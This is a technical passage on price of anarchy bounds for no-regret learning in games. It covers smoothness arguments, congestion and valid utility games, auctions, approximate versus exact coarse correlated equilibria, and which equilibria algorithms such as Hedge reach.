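The bound of 5/2 cannot be improved. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis construct a family of examples in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008). The smallest has three players and six resources, α₁, α₂, α₃, β₁, β₂ and β₃. Each user of a resource pays the number of players using it. Player i can use either αᵢ and βᵢ, or the other two α resources and the next β resource, with β₁ following β₃. If everyone chooses the first option, each player pays 2 and the social cost is 6, which is optimal. If everyone chooses the second, each α has two users and each β has one, so each player pays 5. A player who switched alone would share αᵢ with two others and βᵢ with one, and would also pay 5. The second outcome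 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its social cost is 15, which is 5/2 times the optimum.

Learners are unlikely to end up there. A player's second option never has a lower cost than the first, and its cost is at least 2 higher if any other player uses their first option. Hedge players who start with equal weights would soon abandon the second option and reach the optimal cost. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that the worst equilibria in the standard tight examples are unstable under a broad class of learning dynamics.

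A smoothness bound that is tight in the worst case over all games can still be loose for a particular game. In the six-resource game, the general bound of 5/2 allows a social cost of 10. The game's own parameters, (λ, μ) = (2, 0), lower this to 8, and no other choice of λ and μ does better, but the worst CCE has a social cost of only 6. The smoothness bound is loose here because it compares each player's cost with that of one action, sᵢ*, while the direct proof given earlier averages over all six actions.

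Nadav and Roughgarden show in *The Limits of Smoothness* that the best smoothness bound equals the worst expected cost over all distributions in which the players' regrets for not playing s* sum to at most zero. These distributions include every CCE, but also those in which one player's negative regret offsets another's high regret. When players have different costs or options, this offsetting can make the bound arbitrarily worse than one that limits each player's regret separately.

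### Valid utility games

Valid utility games are a standard example with payoffs. Each player chooses some items from a set, and social welfare depends on the combined set of chosen items. An extra item never lowers welfare, and it adds less when others have already been chosen. Each player's payoff is at least what their choice adds to welfare, and the payoffs sum to no more than total welfare. In an example from Blum and colleagues, cable companies choose which cities to serve, and the companies in each city share its value equally.

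To prove smoothness, start from an outcome s and add the players' optimal choices one at a time, without removing anything. Together, these additions raise welfare from W(s) to at least W(s*). Player i's optimal choice adds at least as much when the only other choices are s₋ᵢ, because there is less to overlap with. The player's payoff from switching is at least this amount. Summing over players gives

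Σᵢ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(s*) − W(s).

The game is therefore (1, 1)-smooth, and every CCE has at least half the optimal welfare. If the players have regret, average welfare is at least half the difference between the optimal welfare and the sum of their regrets.

An example from Roughgarden comes close to this limit. Suppose a city is worth 10 and nine towns are worth 1 each. One company can serve only the city, and each of nine others can serve either the city or its own town. If all ten serve the city, each earns 1, and none of the nine could earn more by moving to its own town. Total welfare is 10, but it would be 19 if the nine companies served their towns. With more companies and a proportionally larger city, the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 1/2.

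Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if the best smoothness bound for the class equals its worst-case price of anarchy for pure Nash equilibria. Valid utility games are tight, and so are congestion games with cost functions from any fixed set of nonnegative, nondecreasing functions. In a tight class, no CCE is worse, relative to its game's optimum, than the worst pure equilibrium across all games in the class. Within one game, CCEs can still be worse than pure equilibria, as in the six-resource game.

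Researchers still use the method for new games. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that its model of choices between ranking technologies is (1, 1)-smooth, so the paper's welfare bound also applies to no-regret play.

### Regret as a percentage of cost

The guarantee can also use Roughgarden's percentage version of ε, in which a player's cost is at most 1 + ε times the cost of any fixed action. Step 2 of the proof then gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the bound becomes

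E[C(s)] ≤ (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)) · C(s*),

provided that μ(1 + ε) is less than 1. For affine congestion games, this equals 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). An error of 10% raises the bound from 2.5 to 2.89, and at ε = 2 or above there is no bound at all.

The failure at ε = 2 comes from the choice of λ and μ. Christodoulou and colleagues replace the inequality for whole numbers with a family of inequalities, one for each positive integer z. They correspond to

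λ = (z² + 3z + 1)/(2z + 1) and μ = 1/(2z + 1).

Setting z = 1 gives the usual values, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. A larger z gives a smaller μ, which makes the bound less sensitive to ε, but also a larger λ. The best z is the largest integer for which z²/(z + 1) is at most 1 + ε. The bound is then (1 + ε)(z² + 3z + 1)/(2z − ε).

| ε | Bound with λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 | Best z | Bound with best z |
|---|---|---|---|
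| 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7.33 |
| 2 | none | 3 | 14.25 |

Christodoulou and colleagues also construct games that reach these bounds exactly, so approximate equilibria can be this inefficient. For large ε, the bound grows roughly as (1 + ε)(3 + ε).

In games where players maximize payoffs, each player's expected payoff in an ε-CCE is at least 1 − ε times what they would get by switching to any fixed action. Expected welfare in valid utility games is then at least (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of the optimum, or about 47% when ε is 0.1.

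No-regret algorithms usually come with additive bounds, and the equivalent percentage error depends on how high costs are. If the best fixed action costs 0.2 per round, a regret of 0.011 is a 5.5% error, and the congestion bound is 2.71. If that action costs 0.02, the same regret is a 55% error, and the bound is 4.94 even with the best z. The additive formula is often more useful for players with very low costs.

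### From the noise level to social cost

Smoothness and the regret bound for Hedge together give a formula that links the noise level to social cost. If k players use Hedge with learning rate η, and each has n actions with costs between 0 and 1, then

expected average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + k/(1 − μ) · ((ln n)/(ηT) + η/8).

As an example, ten players with ten actions each play an affine congestion game for 10,000 rounds. With μ = 1/3, the sum of the regrets is multiplied by 1.5, so the error is 15 times the regret bound for one player. The table shows the result for an optimum of 2.

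| Learning rate η | Regret bound per player | Most that regret adds to social cost | Upper bound on social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0043 | 0.054 | 0.81 | 5.81 |
| 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| 0.43 | 0.054 | 0.81 | 5.81 |

The bound is U-shaped in the noise level because only the regret bound in it varies, and the regret bound is U-shaped. In longer games, the lowest point moves towards more noise. After a million rounds, regret adds at most 0.016 at the lowest learning rate in the table and at most 0.80 at the highest.

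Actual social cost need not be U-shaped. At the best learning rate, the formula allows any cost from 2 to 5.16, a range about five times as wide as the difference between the best and worst bounds in the table. A given game may produce neither the worst CCE nor the costs that cause high regret. In the three-player example above, Hedge players who learn faster reach the optimum sooner, even at learning rates where the regret bound is poor.

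The guarantee may also be too weak to be useful. Ten players with costs of at most 1 each cannot have a social cost above 10, so a bound of 5/2 times the optimum gives no information when the optimum is 4 or more. The guarantee also depends heavily on feedback. For players who see only their own costs, the better of the two regret bounds in the previous section is about 0.13 per round, which can add as much as 1.9 to social cost.

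### Low approximate regret

Foster and colleagues derive a different welfare bound for Hedge by allowing a slightly larger multiple of the optimum in return for a smaller additive error. They say that a player has low approximate regret if, for some ε between 0 and 1,

(1 − ε) × the player's total cost ≤ the total cost of any fixed action + A/ε,

where A depends on the algorithm. Hedge satisfies this with ε = η and A = ln n, as the previous section showed. Summing over players and applying smoothness gives

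expected average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ − η) · C(s*) + k ln n / (ηT(1 − μ − η)),

as long as η is less than 1 − μ. The learning rate now affects the multiple of the optimum as well as the error. A higher η raises the multiple, while a lower η raises the error, so this bound is also U-shaped.

Which bound is better depends on the optimum. With ten players, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the ordinary bound is better if the optimum is 2, at 5.16 compared with 5.43 for the new bound at η = 0.043. If the optimum is only 0.1, the new bound at η = 0.1 is 0.33, which is better than the ordinary bound of 0.41. When the optimum is low, players can therefore have a better guarantee with less noise than the standard formula recommends.

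For a fixed η, the error is proportional to k/T. Syrgkanis and colleagues' optimistic algorithms keep the original multiple, λ/(1 − μ), but their error is proportional to k²/T. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm for players who see only the cost of their own action, with A proportional to n ln T instead of ln n.

Foster and colleagues' results also cover populations that change during the game. In each round, a newcomer with different costs and actions may replace any player, so the optimum can change. Ordinary Hedge adapts slowly because it may have given almost no weight to an action that has become useful. Foster and colleagues mix a little uniform noise into each update to keep every action's weight above a minimum. The welfare error then grows with the number of times players' actions change in a sequence of near-optimal outcomes. The guarantee is therefore useful only if,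 after most replacements, few players' actions need to change to keep the outcome near-optimal.

### Players who behave arbitrarily

Blum and colleagues proved welfare bounds for no-regret play before Roughgarden developed the general theory. They showed that the price of total anarchy equals the price of anarchy in valid utility games and in congestion games with affine costs.

No-regret players can do much better than players who choose the best response to the current outcome. In some valid utility games with k players, best-response play reaches only outcomes with 1/k of the optimal welfare. Blum and colleagues describe one such game in which each player's average payoff approaches zero as the number of players grows, although each could guarantee a payoff of 1 per round. A no-regret player's average payoff could not stay near zero, because always playing the action that guarantees 1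 would have done better in hindsight.

Some of these guarantees hold even when only some of the players learn. If k no-regret players are in a valid utility game with any number of others who behave arbitrarily, perhaps maliciously, average welfare is still, in the limit, at least half of what the k players could achieve on their own. This is because the arbitrary players cannot make the others' optimal choices worthless without contributing to welfare themselves. For example, if arbitrary players already serve a city, a company gains little by entering it, but the city's value already counts towards welfare. The benchmark excludes whatever the arbitrary players could have contributed by cooperating.

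Blum and colleagues prove a similar result for sellers who choose where to set up stalls. With k sellers, any seller with no regret makes at least 1/(2k − 2) of all sales on average, whatever the others do. For ten sellers this is 1/18, a little more than half of an equal share. The proof, which does not use smoothness, shows that a seller who copied the location of a random competitor from a random round would make at least this share of sales on average, so some fixed location does at least as well.

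Blum and colleagues note that some games lack this protection, so adding arbitrary players to them can make both social welfare and the learners' own payoffs arbitrarily bad.

### Private information

So far, each player's payoff function has stayed the same from round to round. In many auctions, though, bidders' values are private and change between rounds. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) models this with a separate population of bidders for each role in the auction. In each round, one bidder is drawn independently at random from each population. Every bidder has a fixed value and uses a no-regret algorithm over the rounds in which they take part.

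They use a version of smoothness for auctions, in which social welfare includes the seller's revenue R. For any values v and bids a, each bidder must have an alternative bid aᵢ*, possibly random, such that

Σᵢ Uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT(v) − μ·R(a),

where Uᵢ is bidder i's payoff and OPT(v) is the highest possible welfare. This guarantees λ/max(1, μ) of the optimum. A first-price auction for several items, in which extra items are worth less to bidders who already have some, has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1, so its guarantee is about 63%. For an auction in which losers also pay their bids, the guarantee is 50%.

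The alternative bid may depend on everyone's values, but a bidder with private information knows only their own. In Hartline and colleagues' proof, the bidder samples values for the others from the correct distributions and chooses the alternative bid for those values. Because real values are independent, the sampled values have the same distribution as the real ones. Averaging over both shows that the auction with private values is smooth with the same λ and μ. Actual bidders do not need to know the distributions, since this deviation is used only in the proof. The argument fails if values are correlated.

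The guarantee for a finite number of rounds is much weaker. If two bidders each have two possible values of at most 1 and ten possible bids, the theorem requires about 250 billion rounds to ensure with 95% probability that welfare, apart from the loss due to regret, is no more than 0.1 below the guarantee. The number is so large because the proof requires every common combination of bidding strategies to be played against a representative sample of values. Real learners may need far fewer rounds.

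### Where smoothness fails

In games that are not smooth, low regret still leads to an approximate CCE, but that equilibrium may have very high social cost. Roughgarden's example is a game in which players pay to build links in a network and have infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Two outcomes s and s* can each connect everyone, while the outcome that combines one player's links from s* with everyone else's from s does not. The left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is then infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy it. Bounds exist for pure Nash equilibria, but their proofs use deviations that depend on the other players' equilibrium actions. In most such models, the worst CCE is worse than the worst pure equilibrium.

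Other games are smooth, but their pure equilibria are better than a smoothness bound can show. When all players choose one resource from the same list and costs are affine, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most 4/3. No smoothness argument can prove this, because a smoothness bound also applies to mixed equilibria, and the six-resource game has a mixed equilibrium with a ratio of 3/2.

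Smoothness also works poorly when social cost is not the sum of the players' costs. Suppose 100 players share 100 identical links, and social cost is the number of players on the busiest link. The optimum is 1. In each round, ten players share one link and the other 90 each have a link to themselves, with the roles rotating evenly. A player's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while any fixed link would have cost 1.99, so nobody has regret, but the social cost is 10 in every round. Blum and colleagues prove that with n links, the price of total anarchy for this measure is at least proportional to √n, compared with about log n / log log n for Nash equilibria.

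*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) extends the method to social costs that differ from the sum of individual costs. Its inequality is

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

At equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so C(s) is at most the right-hand side and the bound is again λ/(1 − μ). If players have regret, the first sum can be smaller than the second by at most the sum of their regrets, which gives the same additive error as before. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* shows that the new bound is at least as good when both methods apply.

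Even a small change to the cost functions can invalidate a bound. The proof for affine congestion games, where costs have the form ax + b, assumes that b is not negative, which is stricter than requiring costs to be positive. Suppose two players each choose one of two servers, and a server with x users costs each of them x − 0.99, which is 0.01 for a single user and 1.01 each for two. If both players choose uniformly at random, they are at a mixed equilibrium with an expected social cost of 1.02, which is 51 times the optimum of 0.02. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that the ratio has no upper limit in such games. Adding 0.99 to every cost makes b zero and lowers the ratio to 3/2. Hedge players would behave identically in both games, because adding the same constant to every action's cost does not change the probabilities that Hedge assigns to the actions.

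A ratio based on total welfare also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) give a two-player game in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged but raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. They propose measuring welfare by the product of payoffs instead of the sum, because the scaling factor then cancels out of the ratio. Their multiplicative version of smoothness gives bounds for this measure that also hold for CCEs. With total welfare, the players' payoffs need a common unit, such as money or travel time, before their regrets can be added. Changing one player's unit also changes the noise level. If the learning rate η is fixed, tripling a Hedge player's payoffs has the same effect on their choices as tripling η would.

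## How far exact and approximate equilibria can differ

An ε-CCE can have very different welfare from every exact CCE, even when ε is tiny. This matters because learners usually still have some regret when they stop after a finite number of rounds. Exact CCEs can also differ widely from each other and from Nash equilibria.

### Two games with a small incentive

In both of the following games, two players each choose A or B, and choosing A gives the other player a payoff of 1. In the helping game, a player also receives a small payoff δ for choosing A. In the temptation game, a player receives δ for choosing B instead.

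| Outcome | Payoffs in the helping game | Welfare | Payoffs in the temptation game | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1 + δ, 1 + δ | 2 + 2δ | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (A, B) | δ, 1 | 1 + δ | 0, 1 + δ | 1 + δ |
| (B, A) | 1, δ | 1 + δ | 1 + δ, 0 | 1 + δ |
| (B, B) | 0, 0 | 0 | δ, δ | 2δ |

In the helping game, choosing A gives a player δ more than choosing B, whatever the other player does. A player who chooses B in a fraction p of rounds therefore has a regret of exactly δp. In an exact CCE neither player has any regret, so p must be 0 for both, and the only exact CCE is (A, A), which is also the optimum. If both players always choose B, each has a regret of δ, so (B, B) is a δ-CCE with welfare 0.

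The temptation game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets δ more from B than from A, whatever the other player does, so the only exact CCE is (B, B), with welfare 2δ. But (A, A) is a δ-CCE with welfare 2, which is 1/δ times as high.

For ε between 0 and δ, a player whose regret is at most ε can choose the worse action in at most a fraction ε/δ of rounds. The lowest welfare of an ε-CCE in the helping game is therefore 2(1 + δ)(1 − ε/δ), and the highest in the temptation game is 2δ + 2(1 − δ)ε/δ. The table shows these values for δ = 0.01.

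| ε | Lowest welfare, helping game | Highest welfare, temptation game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.005 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 |

Within each game, the lowest welfare of an ε-CCE changes continuously with ε, but it changes faster when δ is smaller. No positive ε keeps this welfare close to that of exact CCEs in every game, because the helping game with δ = ε has an ε-CCE with zero welfare even though its only exact CCE is optimal. At δ = 0, the players are indifferent between A and B, so every outcome is an exact CCE, and the lowest welfare of an exact CCE drops abruptly from about 2 at small positive δ to 0.

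Regret does not reflect this loss because it measures only how much a player's choice lowers that player's own payoff. A player who chooses B in the helping game loses δ but reduces the other player's payoff by 1.

### What smoothness gives in these games

The smoothness theorem also covers the helping game, but its bound is very sensitive to regret. Let s* be (A, A), and let m be the number of players who choose A in some other outcome s. If each player switches alone to A, they receive a total of 2δ + m. Since W(s*) = 2(1 + δ) and W(s) = (1 + δ)m, Roughgarden's inequality for payoffs holds with

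λ = δ/(1 + δ) and μ = −1/(1 + δ).

Then λ/(1 + μ) = 1, so every exact CCE is optimal. If the players' regrets are r₁ and r₂, the bound becomes

average welfare ≥ 2(1 + δ) − (r₁ + r₂)(1 + δ)/δ.

In the helping game with δ = 0.01, each unit of regret lowers the guarantee by 101 units, compared with half a unit in valid utility games. The helping game is not a valid utility game because a player who switches to A adds 1 + δ to welfare but may receive only δ.

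Choosing a different λ and μ doesn't solve the problem. When s is (B, B), the inequality requires λ·W(s*) to be at most 2δ, so the guarantee cannot exceed (2δ − r₁ − r₂)/(1 + μ). Setting μ = 0 removes the large multiplier, but then the bound guarantees welfare of at most 2δ even if the players have no regret. For any λ and μ, the bound is zero or negative once the regrets add up to 2δ.

Negative values of μ also occur in cost games, where they make the bound less sensitive to regret rather than more. Nadav and Roughgarden describe two jobs on two machines for which the best parameters are approximately λ = 16/7 and μ = −2/7. The price of anarchy bound is then 16/9, and each unit of regret adds only 7/9 of a unit to the bound on cost. The bound is most sensitive to regret when μ is close to 1 in cost games and close to −1 in payoff games.

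The sensitivity remains even when regret is measured as a percentage. If each player in the helping game receives at least 1 − ε times what any fixed action would have given, welfare is at least (1 − ε)δ/(δ + ε) of the optimum, and some distributions reach this limit. With δ = 0.01, an error of 10% allows welfare as low as 8% of the optimum.

When δ is small, it also takes many rounds to reach a useful welfare guarantee. Suppose two Hedge players play the helping game with δ = 0.01. Their regret bound takes about 3,500 rounds to fall to 0.01, and until then the guarantee is consistent with zero welfare. Guaranteeing 90% of the optimal welfare takes about 350,000 rounds.

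The players do better than this guarantee. With the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound for 3,500 rounds, they play B about 34% of the time, and average welfare is about 1.3. In the temptation game, the same players play A about 34% of the time. Their average welfare is about 0.69, far above the equilibrium value of 0.02, because they are slow to learn that B gives a higher payoff.

### Learning can reach every exact CCE

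Players can reach very different levels of welfare even when their regret vanishes, because they can produce any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) by cycling through a suitable list of outcomes, as in Monnot and Piliouras's construction. After each complete cycle, the frequencies of the outcomes match the CCE exactly, so no player has positive regret. Only an unfinished cycle can leave positive regret, so if the list has K outcomes and costs lie between 0 and 1, regret per round after T rounds is at most K/T.

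This is faster than Hedge's guarantee, so rapid convergence does not imply high welfare. In the version in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, each player stores only their own K planned actions and the costs they expect to observe, and doesn't need to know anyone else's costs. If the observed costs ever differ from the expected ones, the player switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which keeps total regret within about √T.

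Monnot and Piliouras also design an algorithm that reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in any finite game:

1. The players try every outcome to learn their own costs.
2. They send each other these costs, encoded in their choice of actions.
3. Each player computes the same approximate equilibrium.
4. They play it in longer and longer blocks and check whether everyone's action frequencies match it.

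If a player fails a check, everyone uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm long enough to offset any regret from that block. An honest player fails only finitely many checks. Monnot and Piliouras call the method "somewhat unnatural", and the stages before equilibrium play can take exponentially long. Still, the method shows that low regret is compatible with Nash equilibrium as well as with the worst CCE.

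Some CCEs have higher welfare than any Nash equilibrium. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and each player gets −6 for a tie. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, tie a third of the time and average −2 each. If they alternate between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), each averages 0. A player who switched to always playing rock would also average 0, and one who switched to always playing paper or scissors would average less, so this is a CCE.

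Large differences seem uncommon in randomly generated games. Monnot and Piliouras sampled ten million games with two players and two actions each, and a million with three actions each. In many of them, CCEs offered no improvement over Nash equilibria. In the two-action games, the cost of the best Nash equilibrium was never more than about 1.4 times that of the best CCE. The ratio can approach 3/2 in specially constructed games, and they conjecture that it goes no higher. When the best CCE was much better than the best Nash equilibrium, the worst CCE was rarely much worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. We can learn little about games like the helping game from random sampling, however, because it rarely produces games in which a player's incentive is tiny compared with the effect of the player's choice on others.

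The set of CCEs also narrows in congestion games with many small players. A driver who commits in advance to a random route, drawn from the average traffic of similar drivers, faces the average delay on each road. If traffic varies, the actual drivers face a higher average delay, because more of them are on the road when it is congested. In a CCE, switching to the random route cannot help, so traffic on each road must stay close to its average.

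Monnot and Piliouras turn this into a bound for games with fixed roads and routes and delay functions whose slopes stay between fixed positive limits. If each driver controls at most a fraction f of the traffic of their type, a CCE puts all but about f^(1/4) of its probability on outcomes in which at most about f^(1/8) of drivers could gain much by switching routes. These fractions shrink slowly as f falls, and with 10,000 drivers of each type they are still 10% and 32%, before multiplying by unknown constants.

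### Equilibria made entirely of dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if another action is better for the player whatever everyone else does. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a CCE in which players use only strictly dominated actions, even though they have no regret.

In their game, two players each choose a letter, A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each letter also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter but lowers the player's payoff by c, so both duplicates are strictly dominated.

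Suppose the players choose (A⁻, A⁻) half the time and (B⁻, B⁻) the other half. Each gets 1 − c. A player who commits to A avoids the penalty but matches only half the time, and so gets 1/2, which is no better if c is at most 1/2.

To avoid the penalty without losing the coordination, the player would have to replace A⁻ with A and B⁻ with B, and no fixed action does both. But in the helping game, the player has only one better action to switch to, so no exact CCE includes B.

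*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* extends the result to smooth games. In its congestion game, two players each choose one of two resources, whose cost equals the number of users. Each player may also add a useless third resource that costs c. Suppose the players always use different resources, swap them every round and add the useless one. Each then has a cost of 1 + c. A player who instead stayed on one resource without the addition would have a cost of 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5. If c is 0.4, deviating therefore raises a player's average cost by 0.1 per round. This margin is positive, so the play remains an equilibrium when the costs change slightly.

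The social cost is 2.8, compared with an optimum of 2, well within the general limit of 5/2 times the optimum. It is also less than the cost of 3 at the Nash equilibrium in which both players randomize between the two useful resources. Similarly, in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game, the players' total welfare is 2(1 − c), which is at least the welfare of 1 at the mixed equilibrium between A and B. In these examples, playing dominated actions is wasteful, but the players' coordination makes up for the loss.

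In a similar example, a valid utility game has welfare 2 and an optimum of 2 + 2c. As c approaches 1/2, welfare approaches two-thirds of the optimum, which is still above the guaranteed half. The smoothness guarantees hold in all these cases, but they do not imply that the players are acting sensibly.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Social welfare includes the seller's revenue, so it equals the winner's value for the item. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) studies auctions of one item in which the bidders know each other's values. At every Nash equilibrium, a bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value.

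They prove the same for correlated equilibria. If the winning bid were sometimes below the second-highest value, one of the two strongest bidders would win at most half of the rounds with the lowest prices. That bidder could gain by bidding slightly more whenever the mediator recommended a low bid. In a CCE, a bidder can only consider switching to one fixed bid for all rounds, which may be too high in some and too low in others.

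In one of Feldman and colleagues' examples, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. In every round, the loser bids the same as the winner or very slightly less.

| Probability | Price | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | 0.10 | Alice |
| 3% | 0.50 | Bob |
| 11% | 0.80 | Bob |
| 19% | 0.90 | Bob |
| 63% | 1.00 | Bob |

Alice's average payoff is 0.038. Her best fixed bid, just above 0.90, would win 37% of the time at a profit of 0.10, for an average of only 0.037. Bob's average payoff is 1.016, while a fixed bid of 1 would earn him 1. Neither has any regret, but Alice wins 4% of the time, so average welfare is 1.96 instead of 2. The seller receives about 0.91, whereas any Nash equilibrium would bring in at least 1.

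Other coarse equilibria are much worse. The table gives the tight limits over all auctions of this kind.

| Equilibria | Lowest welfare, as a share of the optimum | Lowest revenue, as a share of the second-highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nash and correlated | 100% | 100% |
| CCE without bids above value | 81.4% | 26.4% |
| All CCEs | 63.2% | 26.4% |

The limit of 81.4% occurs when the bidders' values are 1 and about 0.73. The bidder with the higher value then wins only about 32% of the time. The limit of 63.2% matches the smoothness guarantee for first-price auctions, so that guarantee is tight for CCEs but far too low for Nash equilibria of this auction.

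Revenue can be far lower than at a Nash equilibrium even when welfare is at its maximum. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1 and submit identical bids, drawn at random so that the bid is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x from 0 to 1 − 1/e. Each wins half the time. The bids are zero about 37% of the time, and each bidder's average payoff is 1/e, or about 0.37. A bidder who switched to any fixed bid x in this range would win with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) and make a profit of 1 − x, so the average payoff would still be 1/e. Total welfare is 1, as at a Nash equilibrium, but the seller receives only 0.26 on average instead of the full 1.

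Feldman and colleagues note that such a loss of revenue can be seen as a kind of implicit collusion. Such collusion becomes harder with more bidders. If n bidders have the same value, revenue is at least a fraction 1 − n/e^(n−1) of that value, which is 59% for three bidders and 91% for five. A large gap between the two highest values also brings revenue closer to the second-highest value, but welfare may still be lost.

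### Do ordinary algorithms reach these equilibria?

One objection is that only contrived algorithms would produce the worst CCEs, because nobody would program a bidder or driver to follow a prearranged list of bad actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that this is largely right for strictly dominated actions.

One class of algorithms includes regret matching, in which players choose each action with a probability proportional to their positive regret for not having played it more. If a player's largest regret is ε, any action with positive regret earns within ε of the best response's payoff against the opponent's average play. As regret approaches zero, the player therefore chooses only actions that are nearly best responses. A strictly dominated action always earns at least a fixed amount less than the best response, so the player eventually stops using it.

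The calculation is simpler for Hedge. In the congestion game with the useless resource, adding that resource to an action always raises the player's cost by 0.4. With η = 0.043, after 300 rounds a Hedge player chooses an action that includes it only exp(−0.043 × 0.4 × 300), or about 0.6%, as often as the same action without it. In the helping game, B also disappears eventually, but more slowly when δ is smaller.

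The auction results are harder to dismiss. The argument about strictly dominated actions does not apply to bidding above one's value, which is only weakly dominated because it makes no difference when someone else bids even more. Even if bidders avoided such bids, welfare could be as low as 81.4% of the optimum. However, Feldman and colleagues' examples do not show that ordinary algorithms would reach these equilibria.

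Ordinary algorithms do not always lead to Nash equilibria either. In the three-action game that Shapley used against fictitious play, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that average play under their algorithms approaches either the unique Nash equilibrium or a hexagonal cycle. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) shows that in two-player games, a standard family of optimistic algorithms either converges to a Nash equilibrium or leads to a strong CCE, in which any fixed deviation would make a player significantly worse off.

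Many algorithms are also unlikely to converge to mixed Nash equilibria. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies follow the regularized leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. It proves that a Nash equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play under these algorithms only if every player has a single best response, which rules out all mixed equilibria. The set of outcomes that ordinary learning reaches therefore differs from both the set of Nash equilibria and the full set of CCEs.

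### What stronger forms of regret exclude

A stricter requirement is that players have no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and playing it every time that action was played. If every player's swap regret vanishes, the history of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

Requiring a correlated equilibrium excludes strictly dominated actions, because a player would gain by replacing each one with the action that dominates it. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game, a player would gain c per round by replacing A⁻ with A and B⁻ with B. The requirement also restores full efficiency in Feldman and colleagues' auctions. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, it excludes the alternation between scissors and paper, because a player could replace paper with rock. But the players can get the same welfare from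 a correlated equilibrium in which they choose uniformly among the six outcomes without a tie.

Requirements weaker than those of correlated equilibrium may not rule out strictly dominated actions. Proximal correlated equilibria lie between correlated equilibria and CCEs, and common gradient-based algorithms reach them. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that players can still use strictly dominated actions with positive probability in these equilibria.

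Algorithms with no swap regret can be slow when there are many actions, because standard methods need a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions. Newer methods avoid this dependence but need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

Welfare losses can still be large when learners have no swap regret. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the worst Nash equilibria remain possible, including those in congestion games with a social cost 5/2 times the optimum. Correlated equilibria can also be far worse than Nash equilibria. The unbounded price of learning that Monnot and Piliouras report for larger games occurs even at correlated equilibria.

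Play can be unpredictable even when swap regret per round vanishes. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* describes a six-player game with two actions per player in which a continuous-time version of Hedge behaves chaotically, although swap regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The chaos requires exactly symmetric starting points. After small random disturbances, play moves to one of several cycles instead of settling at an equilibrium.

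The stronger requirement makes no difference in the helping and temptation games, which have only two actions. If both players always choose B in the helping game, each player's best replacement is A, which gains exactly δ, so their swap regret equals their ordinary regret. The outcome (B, B) is also an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of δ, so requiring independent choices would not exclude it either. To exclude it, the allowed error must be smaller than δ.

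## Which equilibria particular algorithms reach

A welfare bound that covers every no-regret algorithm must allow for the worst CCE, because Monnot and Piliouras show that some such algorithm reaches it. Any particular algorithm reaches far fewer outcomes, which may not include the worst CCE. In congestion games, Hedge with small steps usually ends at a pure Nash equilibrium, which can have much higher welfare. In some other games, ordinary learning leads to the worst CCE, and no efficient algorithm can do better in every game unless P = NP.

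### Small steps in congestion games

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) prove in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that play in any congestion game approaches weakly stable equilibria when players use multiplicative weights with small learning rates, which may differ between players. A Nash equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one player switches to playing only one of the actions in their current mix, every other player remains indifferent between the actions in their own mix. Every pure Nash equilibrium is weakly stable because each player already uses only one action.

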